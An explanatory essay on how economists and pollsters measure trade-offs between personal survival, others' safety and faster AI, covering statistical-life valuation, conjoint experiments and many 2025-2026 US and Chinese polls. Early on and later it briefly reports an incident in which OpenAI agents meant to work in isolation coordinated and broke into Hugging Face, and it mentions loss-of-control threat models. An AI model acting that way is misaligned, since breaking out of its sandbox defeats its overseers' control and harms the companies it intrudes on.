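# How people trade off their own survival, other people's safety and the speed of AI development

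## What is being traded, and how preferences are measured

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring cures and wealth sooner, but it may also kill people, including people who never agreed to the risk. How fast to develop it is therefore partly a question of how much danger people would accept for themselves, or impose on strangers, to get the benefits early. Pollsters put versions of this question to the public, economists study the risks people already take for money, and experimenters pay volunteers to play games that involve similar trade-offs. These methods measure different things, which is often the only reason their results seem to conflict.

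### A one-year delay

Suppose a government could delay advanced AI by one year. Engineers would use the year to make the systems safer, so everyone's chance of dying because of AI would fall. But medical advances that depend on AI would also come a year later, and some patients they would have saved would die waiting.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) analyses this kind of choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Waiting for it gives safety researchers time to lower the risk of catastrophe, but about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. New medicine would be unlikely to prevent all of those deaths in its first year, so the deaths that a year's delay would fail to prevent are an unknown fraction of 62 million. Waiting also gives governments and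 society more time to adapt, and forecasters whose reasoning appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) held that faster progress raises the danger by shortening that time.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that once AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, capabilities could outgrow human oversight. The group's members, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, say the loss of control could, in the extreme case, lead to human extinction. They call these outcomes uncertain, but point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

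The same researchers think that very rapid progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and note that the present pace would eventually help deliver these benefits anyway. A delay would therefore postpone cures for humanity as a whole, but patients who die in the meantime would never get them.

The choice affects the respondent's own survival, the safety of other people who bear the risk without choosing it, and how soon the benefits arrive. How these relate depends on a person's age and health. A healthy woman of 25 who cares only about staying alive loses little if a cancer drug arrives a year late, and would probably accept the delay to lower the risk from AI. A man of 75 with advanced cancer who is just as self-interested may want the opposite, because his survival depends almost entirely on how soon the drug arrives. People whose lives do not depend on faster development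 may still want it because it would bring them higher incomes or better tools sooner.

To test whether the woman cares about anyone else, we can ask her again, this time with a guarantee that AI will never harm her. If she still wants the delay, she wants it for other people. But other people's interests don't all favor delay. Patients waiting for a treatment never agreed to it, just as people in countries with no say over AI policy never agreed to the AI risk.

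"Other people" may or may not include those not yet born. Bostrom counts only people now alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) gives future generations a separate term but sets it to zero in his baseline, so his main calculation is based on self-interest alone. The choice matters most for existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future), because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

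### Asking people

A stated preference is what people say they would choose when a survey asks them. The simplest way to collect one is an attitude question, in which the respondent agrees or disagrees with a claim. A common example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence claim, signed by AI experts and public figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard whether they agreed with the sentence, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Respondents can agree with such a claim without giving anything up. The same person could also agree that curing cancer quickly should be a global priority, and her answers wouldn't show what she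 would do if the two goals conflicted.

A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of two goods at the expense of the other, for example, "Should the government delay advanced AI by a year to make it safer, or allow it now so that new treatments arrive sooner?" The answer shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so someone who leans slightly towards the delay counts the same as someone who would wait twenty years. The pollster also chooses which goods are traded, and a version that mentions economic growth instead of medical treatments presents a different trade-off.

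In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of each feature. One package might delay AI by a year under international enforcement and cost each household $50, and the other might have no delay, national enforcement and no cost. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this design to study AI regulation. Its 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals, for a total of 256,302 evaluated proposals. The features that varied included whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation.

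Researchers summarise such data in two ways. The marginal mean of a feature is how often people choose the packages that contain it, averaged over everything else in those packages. The average marginal component effect is the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) traces this measure to work by Hainmueller and colleagues in 2014. If people chose packages with a one-year delay 56% of the time and packages without one 44% of the time, those would be the two marginal means. In a simple design with independent features, the effect of the delay would be the difference, 12 percentage points. This effect can occur even if most people don't want a delay, because a minority that always picks the slower package can outweigh a majority that mildly prefers speed but chooses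 based on cost or enforcement.

In contingent valuation, researchers ask survey respondents to put a price on something, with questions such as "What is the most you would pay in extra tax for a one-year delay?" The answer is the respondent's willingness to pay, the most she would give up, in money or another good, to obtain something. Unlike a forced choice, it shows how strongly she feels, at least if she can give a sensible figure for something she has never bought.

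### Watching people choose

A revealed preference is what people's actual choices imply about how much they value things. In a paid laboratory game, the researcher designs the choice and can state the risk exactly. Unlike people who only state a preference, players can win or lose real money. For instance, they might race towards a cash prize, with each fast move adding to the chance that the whole group loses its earnings. But players stand to lose only a few dollars, and they have more control over the outcome of their game than most citizens have over the speed of AI development.

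Outside the laboratory, researchers infer preferences from market and political behaviour. A customer who leaves an AI company over its safety record gives up a product she liked, and a voter who backs a candidate for promising to delay AI development gives up whatever the rival offered on taxes or housing. These choices are hard to interpret because people rarely choose for one reason, and the customer may also have found a cheaper product.

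Wages for dangerous work are the best-developed case. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call the extra pay for job risk the most enduring measure of how individuals make decisions about their own health and safety. Take two building jobs that are alike except that one is on the ground and the other on scaffolding. The scaffolding job adds 1 in 10,000 to the worker's yearly chance of death and pays $1,000 more. If 10,000 people take it, they receive $10 million in extra wages between them, and on average one more of them dies each year. The value of a statistical life is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by the size of that change:

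$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The result here is close to the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the quantity as the extra wages that workers require per expected workplace death, after adjusting for other differences between the jobs and between the people who do them. Much of the work in practice is making those adjustments, because real scaffolders also have different skills from ground workers and put up with worse weather. The method also assumes that workers know the risk. If they think scaffolding is safer than it is, their wages are a poor measure of how much they value their lives.

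The name "value of a statistical life" misleads many people. If a worker accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, but the worker has not agreed to die for that amount. The Environmental Protection Agency says it puts no dollar value on individual lives and uses only what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying.

Surveys can produce the same quantity. *How much is a human life worth*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, quotes the agency's illustration, in which a researcher asks each of 100,000 people what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death in the group, on average. If the mean answer were $100, the group would be paying $10 million to save one statistical life. In *Regulation of Markets*, a set of university lecture slides, Parman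 (2017) gives the example of a person who would pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, which implies a value of $50 million, but warns that such calculations have huge problems in practice.

One known problem in measuring preferences is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. If a woman tells an interviewer that she would give $100 towards AI safety but gives $20 when a collector comes to the door, the bias is $80.

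Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the number of lives or the size of the risk changes greatly. Suppose people would pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and $110 to cut it by 10 in 100,000. The first answer implies a value of $10 million per statistical life, and the second implies $1.1 million. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would get a precise figure and could not tell how much it depended on the size of the risk reduction. Questions about AI are prone to this error because they involve anywhere from a handful of deaths to eight billion.

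### The same values with different beliefs

Even a sincere answer of "slow down" mixes a preference with a belief about how large the risk is. Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who both want as few deaths as possible and count every death equally. Both think that a one-year delay would cause 8 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later, about one in eight of the deaths in a normal year. Both also think that a year of safety work would cut the risk from AI by a tenth. They differ only in their estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, which Ana puts at 10% and Ben at 0.1%.

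Ana thinks the delay would cut the risk by one percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 80 million lives on average, ten times as many as the delay would lose, so she wants to slow down. Ben thinks the same delay would cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. That would save 800,000 lives on average, a tenth as many as the delay would lose, so he wants to go ahead. Under these assumptions, the delay saves more lives than it loses if the risk is above 1%. A poll would record Ana and Ben as having opposed preferences, though Ben would switch sides if he accepted Ana's estimate.

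Clara shares Ben's low estimate but considers a death caused by AI twenty times as bad as a death from disease, because somebody imposed it. She also says "slow down". Ana and Clara give the same answer for unrelated reasons, and reassuring evidence about AI could change Ana's mind but not Clara's.

One remedy is to ask about the belief separately. Kestin and Soares asked their audience a second question, on the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with seven ranges to choose from. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Without that condition, a person who expects governments to slow AI development might report a low risk for that reason. The other remedy is to stipulate the risk ("suppose the chance is 5%") and ask only for the choice. This works if respondents accept the stipulated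 number, but some will still use their own.

Experts disagree about the risks of AI, so their opinions can't be used to judge whether the public's beliefs are correct. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (October 2026) reported that Hinton and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for international oversight of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign, and has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk. This is a disagreement about facts, whatever the three men may think about the value of a life. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a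 sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

### The power to choose

A scaffolder can immediately lower his own risk by taking a job on the ground, but nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe in the same way. Protection from such a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

Jones's model has this feature built in. The chance of extinction depends on total spending to reduce it, which is the number of people multiplied by what each one pays. If 300 million people paid $100 each, the total would be $30 billion. A person who kept her $100 would reduce that total by one part in 300 million and be almost exactly as safe as before.

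A person might want AI development delayed and believe that a delay would save her life, yet pay nothing for it and keep using AI every day, because nothing she buys or refuses to buy would cause the delay. An economist who inferred her preferences from this behaviour, as economists do from scaffolders' wages, would conclude that she hardly cares about the risk. But her survey answers could still be honest, so a gap between what people say about AI and what they do does not by itself prove hypothetical bias.

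## Polls that set safety against speed

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. When asked to choose between safety and speed, about three-quarters or more choose safety. How much these answers reveal depends on which downsides of caution the question includes. Some questions include none, some include slower progress, and a few include the possibility that China might take the lead.

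### Questions that mention no cost

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought it was about right. The Associated Press's article on the poll, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives the last figure as 27%. The respondents came from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random and cannot volunteer. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points.

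Other polls found almost the same majority earlier in the year. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from 17 to 23 February, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 2% said "too slowly", 19% said the pace was about right and 16% were not sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said too quickly, 1% too slowly and 22% about right.

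The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the share of undecided respondents differs between the polls. In the Pew poll, 16% were unsure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll cover 99% of its sample. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in the Pew poll and about 65% in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast". In all three polls, though, hardly anyone wanted AI to move faster.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" may not be thinking about their own survival. In interviews for an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, a 58-year-old truck driver said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a 53-year-old science teacher was worried about AI's effects on children. A 62-year-old woman worried about the loss of personal connections but said the speed didn't bother her.

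Questions about regulation have the same weakness, because respondents can ask for more regulation without accepting any delay in return. In the most recent poll here, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel between 9 and 13 October 2026. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's report *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

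### Slower progress as the price

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank that works on technological competition, asked Americans to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI faster. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% said the government should keep its rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Another 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

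The wording probably increased support for the rules. The cautious option was to "maintain" them and the fast option was to reduce them, so anyone who dislikes change had a reason to pick caution. The cautious option also combined AI safety with data security, so people who have never thought about an AI catastrophe may have picked it because they want companies to protect their medical records. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

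The 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll asked about companies rather than the government. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors. This wording also favours caution, because few people want a company to get something wrong.

The two answers in the Axios Harris result add up to 100%, so it excludes undecided people. If we exclude them from Gallup's result too, the split is 90% to 10% in favor of the rules, a much larger margin than the 77% to 23% in Axios Harris. The difference could come from the mention of data security, from asking about government instead of business, or from the samples.

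In Gallup's poll, 80% chose safety even if it meant slower progress, while in AP-NORC's, which didn't mention a tradeoff, 64% said AI is developing too fast. These results are compatible because AP-NORC also offered the answer "about right". Someone content with the present pace could choose that answer and still tell Gallup that she would keep the safety rules if she had to choose. Comparing the polls therefore can't show whether mentioning slower progress makes people less cautious. That would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to otherwise identical questions that either mention slower progress or leave it out.

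Both questions are also very vague about what people would give up for safety. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or twenty years, and respondents aren't told what would be delayed. Someone who imagines waiting for a better chatbot gives up much less than someone who imagines waiting for a cancer drug.

### When the question mentions China

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about this trade-off between 12 and 15 December 2025. Eight in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

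The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, had asked a similar question in June 2024. It asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter concerned only about national security could easily have chosen it.

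Voters in the same poll were also asked how the United States should use a lead in AI. Half wanted it to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Even the more popular option assumes that the United States is ahead and can make other countries comply.

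CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

These answers are logically consistent, because the United States could develop AI more slowly than it does now and still develop it faster than China. If American companies make ten units of progress a year and Chinese companies make seven, the Americans could slow to eight and still be faster. They could slow to five if China agreed to slow to four.

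The two aims conflict only if slowing down would make the United States slower than China. If American companies had to slow to six units a year to be safe and China stayed at seven, people who gave both answers would have to give up one aim. The CBS results do not show which one they would keep. They also do not show that most people hold both views. If 60% wanted to slow down and 60% wanted to be faster than China, as few as 20% might have said both.

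Gallup's figures are more informative about individuals. In the survey where 80% chose safety rules over speed, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% of them must have given both answers, so most Americans want the country to lead in AI and also want safety rules that could slow development.

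Only 12% of respondents told Gallup that the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 22% said it was falling behind, 34% said it was keeping pace and the rest were unsure. These answers suggest that few people were confident the country could slow down without falling behind, although some who said "keeping pace" may have thought it already had a comfortable lead.

The Fox News question comes closest to showing what people would give up, and voters chose caution by four to one. But Fox News did not tell them that China would take the lead if the United States was careful, so a voter could choose caution and assume that the country would stay ahead anyway. None of these polls asked people whether they would still slow down if they knew that China would overtake the United States.

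### Students in China

A joint slowdown would also need support in China, where the evidence on public opinion is thin. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) reports that from 18 to 20 April 2024, researchers asked 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. About 43% opposed the pause, 35% supported it and 21% were neutral or uncertain.

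Americans had been much more favourable a year earlier. China Brief cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development and 19% to 23% opposed it. In another 2023 survey, by the research institute Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, which may explain part of the gap between the two results.

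The students' answers do not represent Chinese opinion. The students attend the country's two most elite universities, both in Beijing, and the researchers warn against applying the results to the wider population. The researchers promised anonymity but collected the students' WeChat IDs to pay them, and some students may have been afraid to criticise government policy. There were also translation problems, such as "transformative AI" becoming "frontier AI" in Chinese.

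Another Chinese survey, by the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, found a similar level of support. In that survey, 27.4% of respondents supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, about a third favoured some kind of pause.

Although the students opposed a pause, 85% thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, so they did not oppose safety rules. They also saw much less danger than Americans do. 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race. Their opposition to a pause therefore doesn't show that they cared less about human life. Like Ben, who thought the risk was too low to justify a year's delay, they might support a pause if they thought the danger was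 greater.

### Do advocacy groups get different answers?

Many of the polls that find support for slower AI development are paid for by groups that want it, such as the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and found that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The survey also found that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

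The AI Policy Institute's polling goes back to 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for it. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a poll of 1,007 likely voters from 10 to 11 June 2026. This poll drew its respondents from opt-in web panels, so its results depend more on weighting than those from a random sample would.

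The table compares these polls with those from other sponsors that used the most similar wording.

| Subject of the question | Advocacy group | Other sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI | 72% slow down, 8% speed up (AI Policy Institute 2023, from Vox) | 64% too fast, 8% too slow (AP-NORC 2026, from Labow) |
| Slow development with rules, or speed | 73% slow and regulated, 5% as quickly as possible (Future of Life Institute) | 80% keep rules, 9% speed (Gallup, from Vigers and Lall) |
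| Care, or staying ahead of other countries | 75% of each party for care (AI Policy Institute 2024, from TIME) | 8 in 10 for care (Fox News 2025, from Balara) |
| A pause | 64% for (Future of Life Institute) | 58% to 61% for (YouGov 2023, from China Brief) |

On the most similar questions, Gallup and Fox News found larger majorities for caution than the advocacy groups did, although the wordings and years differ. A reader who distrusts the AI Policy Institute can therefore reach much the same conclusion from Fox News's polling.

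An advocacy group chooses which questions its polls ask and which results it puts in its headlines. The AI Policy Institute highlights that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. AP-NORC also asked a question with no trade-off, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

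The Future of Life Institute's questions combined speed with regulation, contrasting slow, heavily regulated development with fast, unregulated development. Someone who wants AI companies to move fast under strict rules has no obvious answer. The institute also gave participants short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking for their views. The descriptions made the questions easier to understand, but reading them may have left participants more worried than the rest of the public.

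The choice of alternatives can change the result far more than the sponsor does. In its 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

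When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. If people answered consistently, a ban was the favourite policy of at most 21% of voters, and at least 42% chose it over no regulation without preferring it to standards. A headline saying that 63% of voters chose a ban would therefore be true but incomplete. The ban would also be temporary, lasting only until research proved the more powerful systems safe.

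The institute found the same pattern with local data centres, which house the computers that run AI. 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% supported the identically worded ban when the alternative was one with safety requirements and job protections.

The institute also says that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. The questions covered different policies, such as national-security testing and mandatory standards, so wording alone doesn't explain the range. The form of the question mattered little when the policy was nearly the same. When voters could support or oppose a formal review before release, 65% supported it, and 68% chose a review like the one for new drugs over a lighter approach.

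### Party and age

Democrats are usually more cautious than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies a lot. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov poll at the start of June, the figures were 71% and 66%. When Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose the rules.

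The parties may have moved apart over the summer of 2026. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown, which could have made Republicans less willing to criticise the pace. In October, ABC News and its partners found that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the government regulated AI too little, a gap of 26 points. But CBS News, which polled only a week before AP-NORC, reported that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. These pollsters asked different questions, so differences in wording could also explain the wider gap in the autumn.

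The results by age contradict each other more directly. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that AP-NORC found this view among 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of Boomers, the oldest group, favoured going slowly, compared with 74% of Gen Z and 63% of Millennials. Caution did not rise steadily with age in that poll, since Millennials were less cautious than the younger Gen Z.

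A change over time might explain some of this. Gallup's (2026) repeated survey with Bentley University found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, young adults most of all. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In October, a poll by ABC News and its partners found the opposite pattern, with 65% of people under 30 saying AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But the age groups are unlikely to have changed places in the four months between the polls.

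Answers probably also depend on what the question asks. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and staying ahead of China, the under-30s were more likely than the older group to choose the careful approach. Older voters may dislike the pace of AI but care more about beating China, although Fox News asked the questions in different polls.

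Like the 75-year-old cancer patient, older people should be more willing to accept a fast pace if they consider only their own interests. The age pattern in the AP-NORC poll fits this prediction, but the pattern in the Axios Harris poll does not. Neither poll is a good test, because neither question mentioned medical treatments. An 80-year-old woman who said AI was moving too fast may have been thinking about phone scams, and she might answer differently if a treatment for her heart disease depended on that pace.

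### Change over time

Several pollsters who asked the same question more than once found growing unease about AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the increase was 13 points.

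In the Bentley-Gallup survey, attitudes to AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026, including during much of the period when Fox News recorded more worry. Both results could be right, because a person who starts using AI at work can find it more useful and more worrying at once.

Views on the pace of development seem to have changed less. The share who said AI was moving too fast was 63% in February, 65% around the start of June and 64% in late September. During that period, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The polls show no clear rise after that news, but they came from three pollsters asking slightly different questions, so they could miss a change of several points. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, a few weeks before YouGov's 65%.

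### How much safety would a delay buy?

None of these questions includes an estimate of how much risk a year of delay would remove. Without one, a government can't use a preference for going slowly to decide how long to wait.

The 80% who chose to keep the safety rules in Gallup's poll could include people who would disagree about a specific delay. If the government proposed a one-year delay that would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, someone who would accept such a delay only for a full-point cut would oppose it. Someone who would accept it for a hundredth of a point would support it, and someone who is worried about data theft and hasn't thought about catastrophes might do either.

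The pause questions have a related problem. The researchers in China asked about a six-month pause but did not say how much safer AI would be afterwards. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until AI is proven safe, without giving a length. Someone who expects proof within six months and someone who thinks it will never come could both support this pause, although the second would be giving up every benefit of more advanced AI.

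## Survey experiments that change the terms of the trade

Several of the polls combined two issues in one question, so it is unclear which issue people were answering. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of a question or text. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in wording must be the cause.

### Messages about an arms race

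In an early experiment of this kind, on rivalry with China, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) tested three short news articles on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an article in favour of heavy American investment to stay ahead. Two other groups read warnings that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

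Participants then judged two statements that each named a downside. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Respondents could accept both statements, so naming the downsides did not force them to choose.

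Only the article quoting Musk changed people's views, slightly lowering support for military investment. The article quoting Hawking also warned of catastrophic war but had no measurable effect. The two articles differed in both the person quoted and the appeal to common humanity, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

More recent polling has asked more directly about the trade-off between regulating AI and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation in April 2026, even when told that this could give China the lead. Those voters may have been giving up something they wanted, since *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, from the research organisation RAND, describes strong support for American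 leadership in AI. But, as in the Fox News poll, they could still assume that the United States would stay ahead.

### How a conjoint experiment produces weights

In a conjoint experiment on delaying AI, a computer picks each feature of a package at random, so packages with a delay are, on average, no more expensive than packages without one. If people choose packages with a delay more often, a difference in cost can't be the reason.

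Take an invented experiment with two features, a one-year delay to advanced AI and a cost of $50 per household. There are four possible packages. Suppose that respondents chose them this often when they appeared:

| Package (invented numbers) | Chosen |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, no cost | 66% |
| One-year delay, $50 | 46% |
| No delay, no cost | 54% |
| No delay, $50 | 34% |

The two packages with a delay are chosen 56% of the time on average, and the two without one 44%, so the delay raises the chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. The free packages are chosen 60% of the time on average, and those that cost $50 are chosen 40%, so the cost lowers the chance by 20 points.

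These effects show how much respondents care about each feature. In this example, they care more about avoiding the $50 cost than about getting the delay. If every dollar counts equally, each one lowers the chance of being chosen by 0.4 percentage points, so a $30 cost would cancel the appeal of the delay. The group is therefore willing to pay roughly $30 per household for a one-year delay. We can calculate this only because one of the features is an amount of money.

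### Safety or innovation in seven countries

The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* to find out what people want AI regulation to achieve. In December 2025 they surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each proposal had three features. Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared three pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

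People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Putting governments in charge instead of firms raised the chance by 2.9 points, as did making the rules international, so safety had about four times the effect of either. The effect of safety was similar in all three areas, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare.

The weights also show what people would give up for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would choose a safety proposal 53% of the time even if its rules were only national and technology firms developed them. They would choose an innovation proposal 47% of the time if it had the more popular features, government control and international rules.

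The 12.5-point effect understates how often people chose safety when the two purposes competed directly. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. The whole effect comes from the other 57%, where people must have chosen safety over innovation by about 61% to 39%, a gap of about 22 points. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each country.

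| Country | Effect of a safety purpose, in percentage points | Share choosing safety when the purposes differed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% |

The American figure of 65% is well below the 80% who chose safety rules in Gallup's poll. One likely reason is that Gallup's alternative was fewer rules, whereas both proposals here were forms of regulation, so supporters of regulation could accept either. Some respondents would also have accepted the purpose they liked less to get the regulator they preferred.

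Others were not reading carefully. About 39% of the whole sample failed a question that tested whether they had read the instructions. But inattention can't explain much of the difference from Gallup, because the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

The preference was also mild. Respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and a safety purpose raised the average rating by only 0.22 points. Even the innovation proposals scored above the midpoint, so many people who chose safety must have been willing to support innovation too.

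In China and India, the effect was statistically significant only when Lundgren and Tallberg did not weight the samples to match each country's population. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, but they were also the most optimistic about AI. Like the Beijing students who opposed a pause, they may have seen little danger.

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A joint slowdown would need both countries, so this is less encouraging for its supporters than the overall preference for international rules.

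"Safety" in this experiment meant much more than survival. The text on the workplace mentioned lost jobs, the one on policing mentioned bias and privacy, and the one on warfare mentioned arms races and human responsibility. None of them mentioned human extinction. A respondent could have chosen safety every time to protect her job and privacy without thinking that AI might kill her.

The benefits of innovation mentioned in the texts had just as little to do with the choice between a safer AI and an earlier cure. They included productivity, security and advantages on the battlefield, but no new medicines. A cancer patient therefore had little reason to think that he might die as a result of choosing safety.

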